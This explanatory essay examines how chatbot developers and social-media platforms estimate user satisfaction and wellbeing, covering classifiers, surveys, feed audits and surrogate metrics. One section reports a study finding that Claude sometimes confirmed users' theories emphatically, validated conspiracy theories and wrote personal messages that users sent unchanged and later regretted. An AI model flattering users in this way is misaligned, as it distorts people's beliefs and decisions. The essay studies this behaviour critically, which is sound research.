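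The figures for severe cases are also less reliable than the validation suggests. Of the roughly 7,200 conversations examined that had moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs, Claude rated 1,140 as severe. If it had rated one in ten of the actually moderate conversations as severe and made no other mistakes, only about 470 of the 1,140 would actually be severe. All of those mistakes would still count as agreement within one level, the standard that more than 95 percent of the ratings met.

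Another scale had a more obvious fault. The researchers designed it to find users who treat Claude as an authority, but it also flagged users who made Claude call them "Master". That was the second most common pattern among the 539 conversations they sorted.

In most conversations that could distort beliefs, users sought confirmation of a theory, Claude gave it in emphatic language, and users built further on the answer. Outright fabrication was less common. Where the concern was users' actions, Claude typically wrote complete messages or plans for personal matters, which users appeared to send or follow unchanged. Anthropic adds that the users involved mostly sought Claude's guidance actively and repeatedly, on personal and emotionally charged decisions.

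### Higher ratings for riskier conversations

Sharma and colleagues also looked at conversations that users had chosen to rate. Those with moderate or severe potential for distortion had higher thumbs-up rates than average, whether the distortion concerned beliefs, value judgements or actions. A developer who trained a model on these ratings might therefore reward responses that risk such distortion.

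The comparison is imperfect evidence that people like being steered. The flagged conversations are mostly personal, while the average includes a lot of coding. Users can discover that a program crashes and give it a thumbs-down within a minute, but they take much longer to find out that advice about a marriage was bad. Comparing flagged and unflagged conversations on the same topic would remove much of this difference.

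The share of thumbs-ups also depends on which users leave ratings. Suppose 60 percent of users are satisfied with both their coding and personal chats. In coding chats, 2 percent of satisfied users and 2 percent of dissatisfied users leave a rating, so 60 percent of the ratings are thumbs-ups. In personal chats, satisfied users feel grateful and rate twice as often, while dissatisfied users rate as often as they do in coding chats. There, 75 percent of the ratings are thumbs-ups, even though users are equally satisfied with both kinds of chat.

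The same uncertainty affects a trend in the study. In the rated conversations, moderate or severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 that month, but the researchers don't attribute the increase to the models. The mix of people who leave feedback may have changed, or people may have come to trust AI with more.

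A further test didn't depend on which users leave ratings. The researchers used synthetic prompts and a preference model (also called a reward model) that its developers had explicitly trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. The model sometimes preferred the response with more potential for distortion. This is a modest result, since the model may still usually prefer the response with less. But it means a developer couldn't count on the preference model to cancel out the bias in the thumbs-ups.

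### A real wish to defer

The high ratings might mean that short-term feedback misses people's long-term interests. Sharma and colleagues also suggest that the ratings might reflect a robust desire to defer. In that case, a thumbs-up for a ready-made message accurately records what the user wanted.

They judge deference by whether the person ends up with false beliefs, or with judgements and actions that don't fit that person's own values. They don't regard it as bad in itself. Children defer to their parents, patients defer to doctors, and some adults choose relationships in which someone else has authority over them.

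The two explanations call for different remedies. If users rate too early, they should give lower ratings when asked again a month later. If they want to defer to the chatbot, their ratings will stay the same, and a company that trains its chatbot to hand decisions back will be overriding that preference.

The study contains a little evidence about later reactions. In one group of about 50 cases, people had sent partners, relatives or exes messages that Claude had drafted or coached them to write, and many said in the same conversation that they regretted it. The researchers' summary includes the phrase "I should have listened to my own intuition". Those who regretted it may have wanted to defer to Claude at the time, but they didn't endorse that choice for long. The study can't show how common such regret is, because it misses regret that users don't express in the chat.

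Regret is a poor indicator of harm when the harm is a false belief. Some users adopted conspiracy theories that Claude had validated, then ended relationships, filed documents or moved home because of them. Most continued to express belief in the theories and expressed no regret. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that these users also kept rating their conversations positively, unlike other users who showed signs of actual harm. If asked about regret weeks later, as Anderson and colleagues propose, someone who still believes a conspiracy theory might well answer that the chatbot had helped them see the truth, and the developer would count that answer as a success.

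### Comparing chat labels with survey answers

In 2025, OpenAI had some survey answers to compare with its labels, unlike Sharma and colleagues. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* describes 25 classifiers, each of which is a question that an LLM answers about a conversation. Five are broad, covering loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, self-esteem and dependence. The other 20 are narrower, such as whether the chatbot called the user by a pet name. To save computation, the LLM answers a narrow question only if it has answered yes to a related broad one, so a wrong "no" to a broad question can cause it to miss the narrower signs.

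OpenAI ran the classifiers on more than 3 million conversations without anyone reading them. It also showed a short survey to two groups, heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode and a random sample of voice users, and got 4,076 responses. Only about 400 people had both survey answers and enough conversations in English to compare.

Among those 400, people who agreed with "I consider ChatGPT to be a friend" had a larger share of conversations that the classifiers flagged. They more often sought support, expressed affection or attributed human qualities to the chatbot. This comparison validates the labels as estimates of users' attitudes to ChatGPT. It does not show whether they estimate wellbeing, because the survey mostly asked how people saw ChatGPT, and a person can call a chatbot a friend whether their life is going well or badly.

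The four-week trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab came closer to validating the classifiers, because participants also answered standard questionnaires. Participants who were lonelier at the start set off the classifiers more often, and those with more social contact set them off less often. The researchers found no similar pattern for initial scores on emotional dependence or problematic use, even though two of the five broad classifiers are meant to detect these. The people who used the chatbot most reported more dependence and set off more classifiers, but this could reflect how much they used it, so it doesn't show that the classifiers detected dependence in what they wrote.

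On the platform, most of the classifiers fired between 3 and 10 times as often in voice conversations as in text ones. In the trial, the researchers assigned people to voice or text and found no clear evidence that voice produced more emotional conversations. Apparently, people who wanted emotional conversations had been choosing voice. A company with only its logs might have blamed the voice feature and redesigned it unnecessarily.

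Most users rarely triggered the classifiers, even among heavy voice users. For most classifiers, the typical rate was under 1 percent of a person's conversations. The classifiers fired regularly for the top tenth of users, and in more than half of conversations for a few people. OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) warns that effects on so small a group may not show up in platform-wide averages. An A/B test that compares average ratings could miss them for the same reason.

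OpenAI uses the labels for descriptive statistics about groups and expects some to be wrong. It checked each classifier on only a small set of internal examples. The survey also missed some people because it appeared as an optional pop-up on the website, while voice mode was at first available only on phones.

### Mood during a conversation

Anthropic has tried to estimate how people feel from the mood they express while talking to Claude. In one analysis, it started with about 4.5 million conversations, removed creative writing and very short role-plays, and kept the 131,484 (about 3 percent) that its classifier labelled as affective. Anthropic validated the classifier on conversations from users who had sent feedback and agreed to share it, so the check relied on the same self-selected group of users who give thumbs-up ratings.

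A change in expressed mood over a conversation is weak evidence about wellbeing, even if the classifier labels every message correctly. People often open a chat when they are upset, and someone who starts when they feel worst will probably sound calmer twenty minutes later whatever the chatbot writes. They may also thank the chatbot only out of politeness. If it annoys them, they may leave without saying so, and the last recorded mood will be from before they gave up.

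Chatting with a bot can make people feel better without having a lasting benefit. In the trial with new university students, people felt less negative after chatting with a supportive bot but weren't less lonely two weeks later. To show a lasting benefit, a company would have to ask the same people again later and compare them with another group.

Averages across many kinds of conversation are also hard to interpret. Anthropic found that a category such as "coaching" could contain anything from career advice to philosophical discussion. A more cheerful ending might mean that a user has solved a career problem or merely that they enjoyed a philosophical argument.

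### Asking Claude's users how their lives are going

In December 2026 Anthropic published *Wellbeing and AI use*, a study in which it did go back to the same people. It surveyed 2,192 Claude users in March, surveyed 624 of them again in September and matched their answers to records of their use (Faisal, *Anthropic Study of 2,000 Claude Users*, 2026). The questions covered life satisfaction, relationships, how capable people felt and how well they knew themselves. The study reports that people's approach to AI tended to be more closely linked to their wellbeing than how much they used Claude.

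On Claude.ai, the ordinary chat service, wellbeing had almost no relationship with minutes of use, days of use, number of conversations or time since joining, even among the heaviest users. Heavier users of Claude Code, the programming tool, were slightly more satisfied with their lives and felt slightly more capable. Deliberate use, as opposed to use out of habit, was associated with higher wellbeing. It correlated at 0.36 with self-knowledge, 0.29 with relationships, 0.21 with feeling capable and 0.17 with life satisfaction. These correlations are modest, and deliberate use accounts for about 3 percent of the variation in life satisfaction.

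The difference between how amount of use and deliberate use relate to wellbeing is probably smaller than it looks. Minutes of use came from Anthropic's records, whereas people reported both their deliberate use and their wellbeing themselves. A good mood or a habit of agreeing can therefore create a correlation between the two self-reports, but not between a self-report and the records. If mood on the day correlated at 0.4 with each set of answers, that alone would produce a correlation of 0.16 between deliberate use and life satisfaction, nearly all of what Anthropic found.

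The questions also overlap in content. Anthropic asked people whether they felt in control of how much they used AI, and 76 percent said they did. People who feel in control of their lives in general would probably say yes, and would probably also report feeling capable and knowing their own minds. A link between these answers therefore doesn't show that teaching people to use Claude more deliberately would make them happier.

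The lack of a link between loneliness and amount of use in the survey is also consistent with the trial by Zhao and colleagues, which found that two weeks without AI assistants lowered loneliness by 0.10 standard deviations. If the heavier-using half of Claude's users differed from the lighter half by that much, the correlation would be only about 0.05. With 2,192 people, chance alone produces correlations larger than 0.04 about one time in twenty, so an effect the size of the trial's could easily exist and barely show in the survey.

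The survey also can't separate the effects of AI from differences in who chooses to use it. The same is true of a Harvard-led study that Faisal mentions, in which daily AI users were 30 percent more likely to have moderate depression.

### What changed in six months, and for whom

One of the four scores, for feeling capable, fell from an average of 4.21 out of 5 in March to 4.12 in September, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic甩出重磅报告！用了Claude半年，有人觉得自己变傻了？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study. The biggest drop was on a question about building new skills and knowledge.

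Young people accounted for more than their share of the change. Both reports give a fall of 0.27 points for people aged 18 to 24, but Faisal applies it to the whole capability score and 凤凰网 to the skills question alone. In interviews, 25 percent of these young people said that one of their skills had deteriorated because of AI, compared with 7 percent of interviewees aged 45 or older. The most common examples were writing code line by line and thinking independently.

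Anthropic found that rising use of Claude did not explain the decline, and people whose use increased over the six months felt slightly more capable. The company also points out that many young people start a course or a job in September, when anyone might feel less competent than they did in March. A comparison group of young people who don't use AI would help to settle the cause, but the survey had none. The interviews are also weak evidence, because people can report that they write less code by hand but may not be good judges of whether they could still do it.

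Critics have focused on the survey's questions and dropouts. Anthropic wrote its own questions instead of using validated scales. Jon-Patrick Allem, a public health researcher at Rutgers University, told Al Jazeera that using validated measures would have been "fairly easy" (Faisal), and questioned whether the results apply beyond the sample. Christopher Ferguson, a psychologist at Stetson University, noted the conflict of interest in a company studying its own product. He still thought the findings matched his observation that time spent with AI doesn't appear to be linked to poor mental health and that what people do with it matters more.

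Allem's point about the questions seems right to me, and it matters in practice. Just under 70 percent of participants said that life was going well or very well, close to the figure for the general public, but that comparison depends on how closely the questions match. Using the OECD's 0 to 10 question would have let anyone compare the results for Claude's users with national surveys or with the trials.

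Only 28 percent of the original group answered in September. Because Anthropic compared the same 624 people at both times, dropout can't explain the changes it measured, but the results could still be misleading about the people who dropped out. If life satisfaction held steady among the 28 percent who answered and fell by 0.2 points among the rest, the original group's average would have fallen by 0.14 points, but the survey would have shown no change. People who had stopped using Claude because it was bad for them might be especially unlikely to answer another survey from Anthropic.

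### Questions that nobody can check

Surveys of this kind reach a few thousand people, while a classifier can label every conversation. In the pilot with Anthropic Insights, the labels came from Claude's answers to outside researchers' questions. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) describes several ways these answers can be wrong. Anthropic removed all the results for one of the Oxford group's questions because it strongly suspected that a badly phrased prompt had led the tool to describe conversations misleadingly.

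Much of the error comes from questions that require an answer for every conversation. In a hypothetical example in the appendix, Claude is asked about each user's attitude to running. It would find one even for a user who only wanted book recommendations, perhaps deciding that they dislike running because reading is a stationary hobby. Similarly, if a researcher asks what went wrong in each chat, Claude will find faults even in chats where nothing went wrong. Asking "what is making this user unhappy?" would lead it to overreport unhappiness. Anthropic recommends always offering an answer such as "nothing notable".

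The descriptions also tend to make things sound worse than they are. Anthropic instructs the tool to describe harmful behaviour clearly, and Claude tends to do the same without being told, so agreeing with a user can become "uncritical sycophancy" and a correct answer without caveats can become "overconfidence". Running the tool twice on the same data produces different groups of conversations, so small differences in group size may be due to chance. The disempowerment study partly avoided these problems because its percentages came from fixed scales that included "none", and it used the grouped descriptions mainly to illustrate and explain those percentages.

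Even a carefully worded question can be ambiguous. Stanford's Social and Language Technologies Lab found that over half of the conversations in its sample involved people delegating consequential tasks, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo. Nearly any work email affects others, so a stricter definition might have given a much smaller figure. The lab couldn't read the conversations to see which cases were borderline.

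Anthropic found that some questions that worked on WildChat, the public test set, failed on Claude's traffic. This can happen even if the classifier is equally good on both, because distress may be rarer in the real traffic. For example, a question might catch 90 percent of distressed users and wrongly flag 2 percent of the others. If 20 percent of users in the test set are distressed, 92 percent of the flags are right. If only 1 percent are distressed in the real traffic, 31 percent are right. The real traffic can also contain kinds of conversation that the test set lacks, such as long work sessions in which "this is killing me" refers to a spreadsheet.

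Anthropic validated the tool by hand and found that the group descriptions clearly fitted all but about 3 percent of conversations, but this check covered only the topic of each conversation. According to the appendix, nobody validated judgements of users' emotional state in that work, and researchers shouldn't cite its accuracy figures in support of them. The Oxford group's early results on how people feel while using Claude depend on judgements of this kind.

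Most of these limits exist to protect privacy, and with good reason, since people tell chatbots things they wouldn't want a researcher to read. Researchers can get around this by asking for consent, as OpenAI and MIT did in their trial when they asked participants for permission to analyse their individual conversations alongside their questionnaires. A company could do the same with a random sample of its ordinary users and check its labels against what they report. However, those who agreed would know that someone was studying their chats, and the people with the most to hide would probably refuse.

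## The record of recommender systems

Recommender systems choose the posts and videos that people see on services such as YouTube, Facebook and X. They were estimating what people want long before chatbots were. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), which summarises a workshop with experts from 15 platforms, reports that services with more than 10 million monthly users each run between 10,000 and over 100,000 experiments a year. Most of the results are private, and much of what is public comes from leaks and company blogs. But some public results cover years of use, whereas the chatbot trials lasted about a month at most.

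### How a feed combines its predictions

When someone opens a feed, the system predicts how they would react to each candidate post. Most platforms then take a weighted sum of the predictions, according to Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, which reports on an earlier workshop. A simple version is

$$\text{score} = w_1 P(\text{click}) + w_2 E[\text{minutes watched}] + w_3 P(\text{satisfied})$$

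where the last term is the predicted chance of a good survey answer. Real formulas often have hundreds of further terms and adjustments.

Suppose a user has a 30 percent chance of clicking on a gossip clip, would watch it for 2 minutes on average and has a 40 percent chance of being satisfied. For a piano lesson, the figures are 10 percent, 2.5 minutes and 80 percent. With weights of 1 for clicks, 0.1 for minutes and 0.2 for satisfaction, the gossip clip scores 0.58 and the piano lesson 0.51. If the company raises the weight on satisfaction to 0.5, the piano lesson ranks first, with 0.75 to the clip's 0.70. The ranking changes although the predictions stay the same, so even accurate estimates of satisfaction have little effect if the company gives them little weight. Companies often look for the weights that best keep people coming back, though these weights are difficult to estimate.

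*On YouTube's recommendation system* (2021) explains why YouTube stopped relying on clicks. A tennis fan looking for Wimbledon highlights might click on one video after another of people talking about the match, and each click would count as a success even though the fan hadn't found the highlights. When YouTube added watch time in 2012, views immediately fell by 20 percent. It later added surveys, because people can also regret the time they spend watching.

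### Predicting the answers of people who were never asked

Very few video views come with a survey answer. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Chinese video company Kuaishou shows its satisfaction question on about 0.5 percent of views and that users click on fewer than 2 percent of those questions, which amounts to less than one answer per 10,000 views. Platforms therefore train a model on the answers they have and use it to predict everyone else's. YouTube asks for one to five stars, counts only four or five as time well spent, and keeps some answers out of training to check the predictions.

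Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a model that predicts how well a video matches a person's interests. Its inputs include the main ranking system's existing predictions, such as the chance of a like. When Meta's older rule marked a video as a good match, users agreed about 48.3 percent of the time, compared with about 63.2 percent for the new model. In a test with more than 10 million users, using the model in ranking raised the number of high survey ratings by 5.4 percent and cut low ones by 6.84 percent. Engagement and retention (whether people keep coming back) also improved, which is useful additional evidence because a model trained on survey answers should be expected to raise survey ratings.

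Individual predictions can still be poor. One platform told Cunningham and colleagues that its models' predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with real answers, similar to the correlation for generic LLM judges predicting users' ratings of chatbot replies.

The answers also depend on whom the platform asks and how. Kuaishou asks only people who have watched at least seven seconds or half of a video, so those who skip it immediately can't say they disliked it. Several workshop participants said that people rarely choose anything below 4 on five-point scales. To spread the answers out, YouTube has tried options ranging from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding".

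Kuaishou checked its survey by showing that people who said they were satisfied with a video also engaged with it more than usual. This is some evidence that the answers are meaningful. But the survey is most useful when it disagrees with behaviour, and a correlation can't show which is right in those cases.

*Retentive Relevance*, a 2026 paper by Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues at Meta, compared three survey questions by how much the answers improved predictions of whether someone would return the next day. Without a survey, the prediction was right 78 percent of the time. Asking people how likely they were to return for similar posts raised this to 83 percent. Asking whether the video was worth their time, or matched their interests, made no significant difference.

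Unsurprisingly, users' answers to a question about returning predict whether they return. The question is therefore useful to a company whose target is retention, but that doesn't make it a better measure of what users get from the app, because someone who wishes they could stop opening it might honestly answer "very likely".

### An audit of Twitter's ranking

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, tested whether Twitter's engagement-based ranking showed people what they said they wanted. In February 2023 they collected the first ten tweets the algorithm had chosen for each of 806 American users, and the ten most recent tweets from accounts each user followed. The users then answered questions about all the tweets in shuffled order. The table shows how the algorithm's choices differed from the most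 recent tweets.

| Outcome | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweets | +0.47 |
| Hostility towards the author's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's own anger | +0.27 |
| Reader's own happiness | +0.12 |
| Reader's feelings about the other political side | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see such tweets (all tweets) | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets (political tweets) | −0.18 |

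Users barely preferred the algorithm's choices overall, and they liked its political choices less. But their behaviour suggests a much stronger preference. Cunningham and colleagues cite an analysis in which Twitter users with a chronological feed saw about 38 percent fewer tweets a day. In 2020 experiments, a mostly chronological feed cut time spent by 20 percent on Facebook and 10 percent on Instagram.

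The comparison is limited because people may enjoy a feed more or less than their ratings of single tweets would suggest. The participants were also younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general, and the audit measured one moment rather than the effects of months of use.

Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the ten tweets each user most wanted to see. It was less angry and less partisan, and it made readers happier. But it became less partisan almost entirely by dropping tweets from the other political side, and the share of tweets hostile to that side stayed about the same. Ranking tweets by what users say they want may therefore show them more of what they already believe. However, the researchers had only about 20 tweets per person, and a platform with more to choose from might be able to find civil tweets from opponents that users would welcome.

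### Why longer sessions can mean less value

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) show in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* that a gap between engagement and preference can arise even on a platform that only wants to please its users, although many people attribute the gap to platforms putting profit first. The paper compares this well-meaning platform to a party host who sees a guest finish the crisps and refills the bowl, when the guest was hoping someone would take it away.

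In their model, a user has a deliberate side and an impulsive side. Each item is worth $v$ on average to the deliberate side and costs $W$, the value of whatever else the person could be doing. After each item, the deliberate side still wants more with probability $q$. Once it has had enough, the user keeps going only while the impulsive side wants another item, which happens with probability $p$ each time. Kleinberg and colleagues call this the content's "moreishness". The expected number of items in a session, $T$, and their net value to the user, $S$, are

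$$T = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad S = \frac{v-W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}$$

The deliberate side decides whether to open the app, and leaves it closed if $S$ would be negative. The table uses invented values of 1.5 for $v$ and 1 for $W$.

| Content | Items per session | Net value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Original ($q$ = 0.8, $p$ = 0) | 5 | 2.5 |
| Interesting for longer ($q$ = 0.83, $p$ = 0) | 6 | 3.0 |
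| More moreish ($q$ = 0.8, $p$ = 0.5) | 6 | 1.5 |
| Very moreish ($q$ = 0.8, $p$ = 0.7) | 7.3 | 0.2 |
| Extremely moreish ($q$ = 0.8, $p$ = 0.75) | 0 | 0 (the user quits) |

A platform that records only session length can't distinguish the second row from the third. If it keeps making its content more moreish, sessions get longer until the user suddenly leaves.

Retention is also almost useless as a warning sign. With very moreish content, users still come back even though a visit is worth less than a tenth of what it was to them. In this model, returning shows only that a visit is better than nothing.

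The model shows that this can happen but doesn't measure how often. It also defines the person's real preferences as the wishes of their deliberate side, and someone who enjoys an aimless evening online might dispute that definition. Kleinberg and colleagues don't treat all impulsive appeal as bad, because content that is hard to put down may also be more valuable.

### What platforms have disclosed

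Early engagement can mislead a company even about later engagement. Sigerson and colleagues list several cases in which the two went in opposite directions.

| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube demoted sensational videos | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time above the comparison group's after three months |
| Facebook stopped demoting clickbait and other low-quality posts for some users | More activity after one month | Less activity after two years |
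| Facebook sent only relevant notifications | Less time spent | More time spent after a year |

In all three cases, the version with better content or fewer interruptions looked worse at first, so a company that decided after two weeks would have chosen the wrong version.

These later results still concern how much people used the service. Platforms have disclosed less about wellbeing, and most of what they have disclosed shows no effect. In 2018 Facebook surveyed 100,000 people about ranking changes meant to promote "meaningful social interactions". Those who had the changes reported the same general wellbeing as a group that had gone without them for six months. Hiding the number of likes on Instagram reduced reports of negative social comparison by 2 percent but had no effect on wellbeing. Participants in the workshop held by Cunningham and colleagues said that ranking changes typically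 move such broad measures by less than 0.05 standard deviations within six months.

Feeds could still be harmful despite these results, because each experiment only compared two versions of a feed, and an average can hide harm to a small group, such as people with eating disorders who see diet videos. The results do suggest that wellbeing surveys are hard to use for everyday decisions, since detecting an effect of 0.01 standard deviations would take roughly 157,000 answers for each version.

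### Testing other rankings, and no social media at all

Outside researchers can now change people's feeds without a platform's help. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) used a browser extension to alter what 9,386 Americans saw on Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months around the 2024 election. They randomly assigned each person to a normal feed or to one of five alternatives, such as one that promoted constructive posts or one that added reliable news.

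Across all five alternatives, hostility between political sides fell by 0.027 standard deviations. People spent 0.37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 fewer on Reddit, but 0.32 more on X. They also reported slightly worse experiences on social media (0.038 standard deviations), but their wellbeing did not detectably change.

The best ranking depends on the measure. Adding news reduced hostility by 0.044 standard deviations but worsened people's experiences by 0.068. Promoting constructive posts and demoting toxic ones reduced hostility by almost as much (0.042) and had no significant effect on experiences. The extension worked only on desktop computers, while most people use social media on their phones, so the effects might be larger if a platform made the same changes.

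Stray and colleagues describe two other experiments on X, which had different results. Piccardi and colleagues (2025) demoted posts expressing partisan hostility for ten days, and feelings towards the other side improved by about 2 points on a 100-point scale. Gauthier and colleagues (2026) switched people between the algorithmic and chronological feeds and found no change in hostility, so removing the algorithm apparently doesn't have the same effect as replacing it with a better one.

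Other researchers have asked people to stay off social media entirely. Kleinberg and colleagues cite trials by Tromholt and by Allcott and colleagues in which people who stayed off were no less happy, and some seemed happier. The AI deactivation trial had a broadly similar result, with loneliness falling slightly. These results are evidence against the idea that hours of use measure how much people benefit. But someone who leaves on their own still has friends who use the service, so these trials can't show what would happen if everybody left.

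### Predicting long-term effects from short tests

Most experiments on platforms last between three days and three months, but companies care about results over quarters or years. A common solution is the surrogate index, developed by the economist Susan Athey and colleagues. It has three steps:

1. Using past data, the company fits a model that predicts the long-term outcome from early measures, such as the first week's clicks and visits, and from users' characteristics.
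2. It runs a short experiment and uses the model to predict the long-term outcome for each user.
3. It subtracts the average prediction for users with the old version from the average for users with the new one.

*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) sets out three assumptions behind the method. First, assignment to versions must be as good as random, which a company can ensure. Second, the early measures must capture every way the new version affects the outcome, so that once you know them, knowing which version a user had doesn't help you predict the outcome. This assumption is called surrogacy. Third, the relationship between the early measures and the outcome must be the same in the past data as in the new experiment.

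Many experts at the workshop doubted that these assumptions hold on their platforms. A permanent change keeps affecting people after the test ends, in ways that don't show up in the first week. People with more free time use an app more both this week and next year, so early use seems to affect later use more than it does. In a 21-month experiment with advertising on the music service Pandora, methods that relied on non-experimental data sometimes got even the direction of the long-term effect wrong.

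### A worked surrogate paradox

When a change improves an early measure that goes with a good outcome, but makes the outcome itself worse, statisticians call it the surrogate paradox. Suppose that people's wellbeing depends on two kinds of viewing on a video app. Each daily minute of videos they choose adds 0.02 points, and each minute of late-night autoplay takes away 0.03, because it costs them sleep:

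$$\text{wellbeing} = 6 + 0.02 \times \text{chosen} - 0.03 \times \text{autoplay}$$

In the company's past data, everyone watched 10 minutes of autoplay, and only chosen viewing varied. Total watch time was therefore perfectly correlated with wellbeing, and the company fitted the index $5.5 + 0.02 \times \text{total}$. It then tested a more aggressive autoplay.

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
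| Chosen viewing, minutes | 40 | 35 |
| Autoplay, minutes | 10 | 30 |
| Total watch time, minutes | 50 | 65 |
| Wellbeing predicted by the index | 6.5 | 6.8 |
| Actual wellbeing | 6.5 | 5.8 |

The index predicts a gain of 0.3 points, but people lose 0.7. Surrogacy fails because total watch time doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of viewing. Recording autoplay separately wouldn't be enough to fix the index, because everyone in the past data had the same amount, so its effect couldn't be measured. The company would have to vary autoplay and wait to see how people fared.

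Sigerson and colleagues report that such reversals are rare, and that people overestimate how common they are because reversals make interesting papers. The exceptions tend to involve content quality, pricing and aggressive attempts to make money from games. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) compared predictions from 14 days of data with effects measured at 63 days in 200 experiments at Netflix. The two led to the same conclusion about 95 percent of the time.

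That figure is less impressive than it sounds if most changes do nothing. Suppose 10 of 100 new versions deserve a launch, and the index misses three of them but is right about the rest. It would agree with the long test 97 percent of the time but miss 30 percent of the good ones. Netflix's index found 79 percent of the versions worth launching on one measure and 65 percent on another.

The index and the long-term outcome in the Netflix study also used the same measure, with the outcome recorded later. Predicting two months of engagement from two weeks of engagement is much easier than predicting wellbeing from clicks.

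### Choosing a proxy from past experiments

Instead of asking which users do well later, a company can look at its past experiments and ask which early measures moved in the same direction as the long-term outcome. Workshop participants generally preferred this approach, because random assignment removes differences such as free time. Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, rate a proxy by

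$$\text{quality} = \frac{\text{alignment}}{\sqrt{1 + \text{noise}/\text{signal}}}$$

Alignment is the correlation, across experiments, between a change's true effect on the proxy and its true effect on the long-term outcome. Signal is the variance of the true effects on the proxy across experiments, and noise is the variance in the current experiment's result due to chance. Larger experiments have less noise, so the best proxy depends on the experiment's size. The invented figures below use long-term wellbeing as the outcome.

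| Proxy | Alignment | Noise/signal in a small test | Quality in a small test | Quality in a test 100 times larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likes | 0.3 | 1 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| Return visits | 0.5 | 4 | 0.22 | 0.49 |
| Early wellbeing survey | 0.9 | 99 | 0.09 | 0.64 |

The survey is the worst choice in the small test, even though it is by far the best aligned. A company that cared only about wellbeing could therefore have good reason to use return visits for small tests, and it would need much larger tests to do better.

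The alignment column is the hardest to fill in. Tripuraneni and colleagues learned from 307 experiments on a recommender system, and Netflix chose a new metric by checking how well different launch rules would have worked in 123 past tests. In both cases the company already tracked the long-term outcome. To learn how well likes are aligned with wellbeing, a company would need many long experiments that also measured wellbeing.

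Chance can also make a proxy seem to track long-term results more closely than it does. If more enthusiastic users happen to land in one group, that group will have both more likes and better long-term results, even if the change being tested had no effect. One remedy is to split each experiment's users in half at random, then compare the effect on likes in one half with the long-term effect in the other.

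A proxy can also stop working once teams aim for it, as Goodhart's law suggests. A workshop participant gave the example of a company that finds that activity on day 7 predicts activity on day 60. A team could then raise day-7 activity by sending everyone a notification every seven days, but it would no longer predict activity on day 60.

### What carries over to chatbots

Sigerson and colleagues note that chatbot developers may face a similar problem when they change a model or its instructions. Several of the lessons probably carry over. Chatbot companies also have few survey answers and many conversations, so they will have to predict satisfaction for most users. Flattery resembles clickbait because people respond to it at once and may tire of it later. Content quality is also one of the areas where early and later results are most likely to conflict.

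Time spent is an even worse proxy for a chatbot than for a feed, because people often want an answer so they can get on with something else. Search engines had this problem first. When Microsoft made Bing's results worse in an experiment, people put more effort into refining their searches to complete the same task, and gradually came back less often. More messages to a chatbot could likewise mean that its answers are getting worse.

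Other parts of the record are less useful for judging chatbots. A feed chooses among existing posts, and thousands of people may react to the same post, so a platform can learn that it is misleading or that people on both political sides like it. A chatbot writes a new reply for each user, which leaves much less evidence about any one reply and far more room to find replies that an estimate overrates. Its advice can also change what someone does about a job or a marriage, so the small effects of ranking changes on wellbeing may be a poor guide to the effects of chatbots. However, developers can check whether a chatbot's code runs or a refund went through, whereas watching most videos involves no task to complete.

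Retention is a better target than clicks, but it is still a proxy for wellbeing. Someone might return to a companion chatbot every night because it helps, or because they have stopped calling their friends. Someone else might stop using it because it helped them make friends. A company that validated its satisfaction estimates against retention would count the person who stopped as a failure.

For long-term outcomes, Sigerson and colleagues conclude that nothing replaces a well-run long experiment, and that even a few such experiments are enough to check an index. A chatbot company could keep a random group of users on an older version for six months and survey everyone about their wellbeing, much as Facebook did in 2018. The company would probably have replaced the newer version several times by then, so the experiment would measure the combined effect of all those updates.
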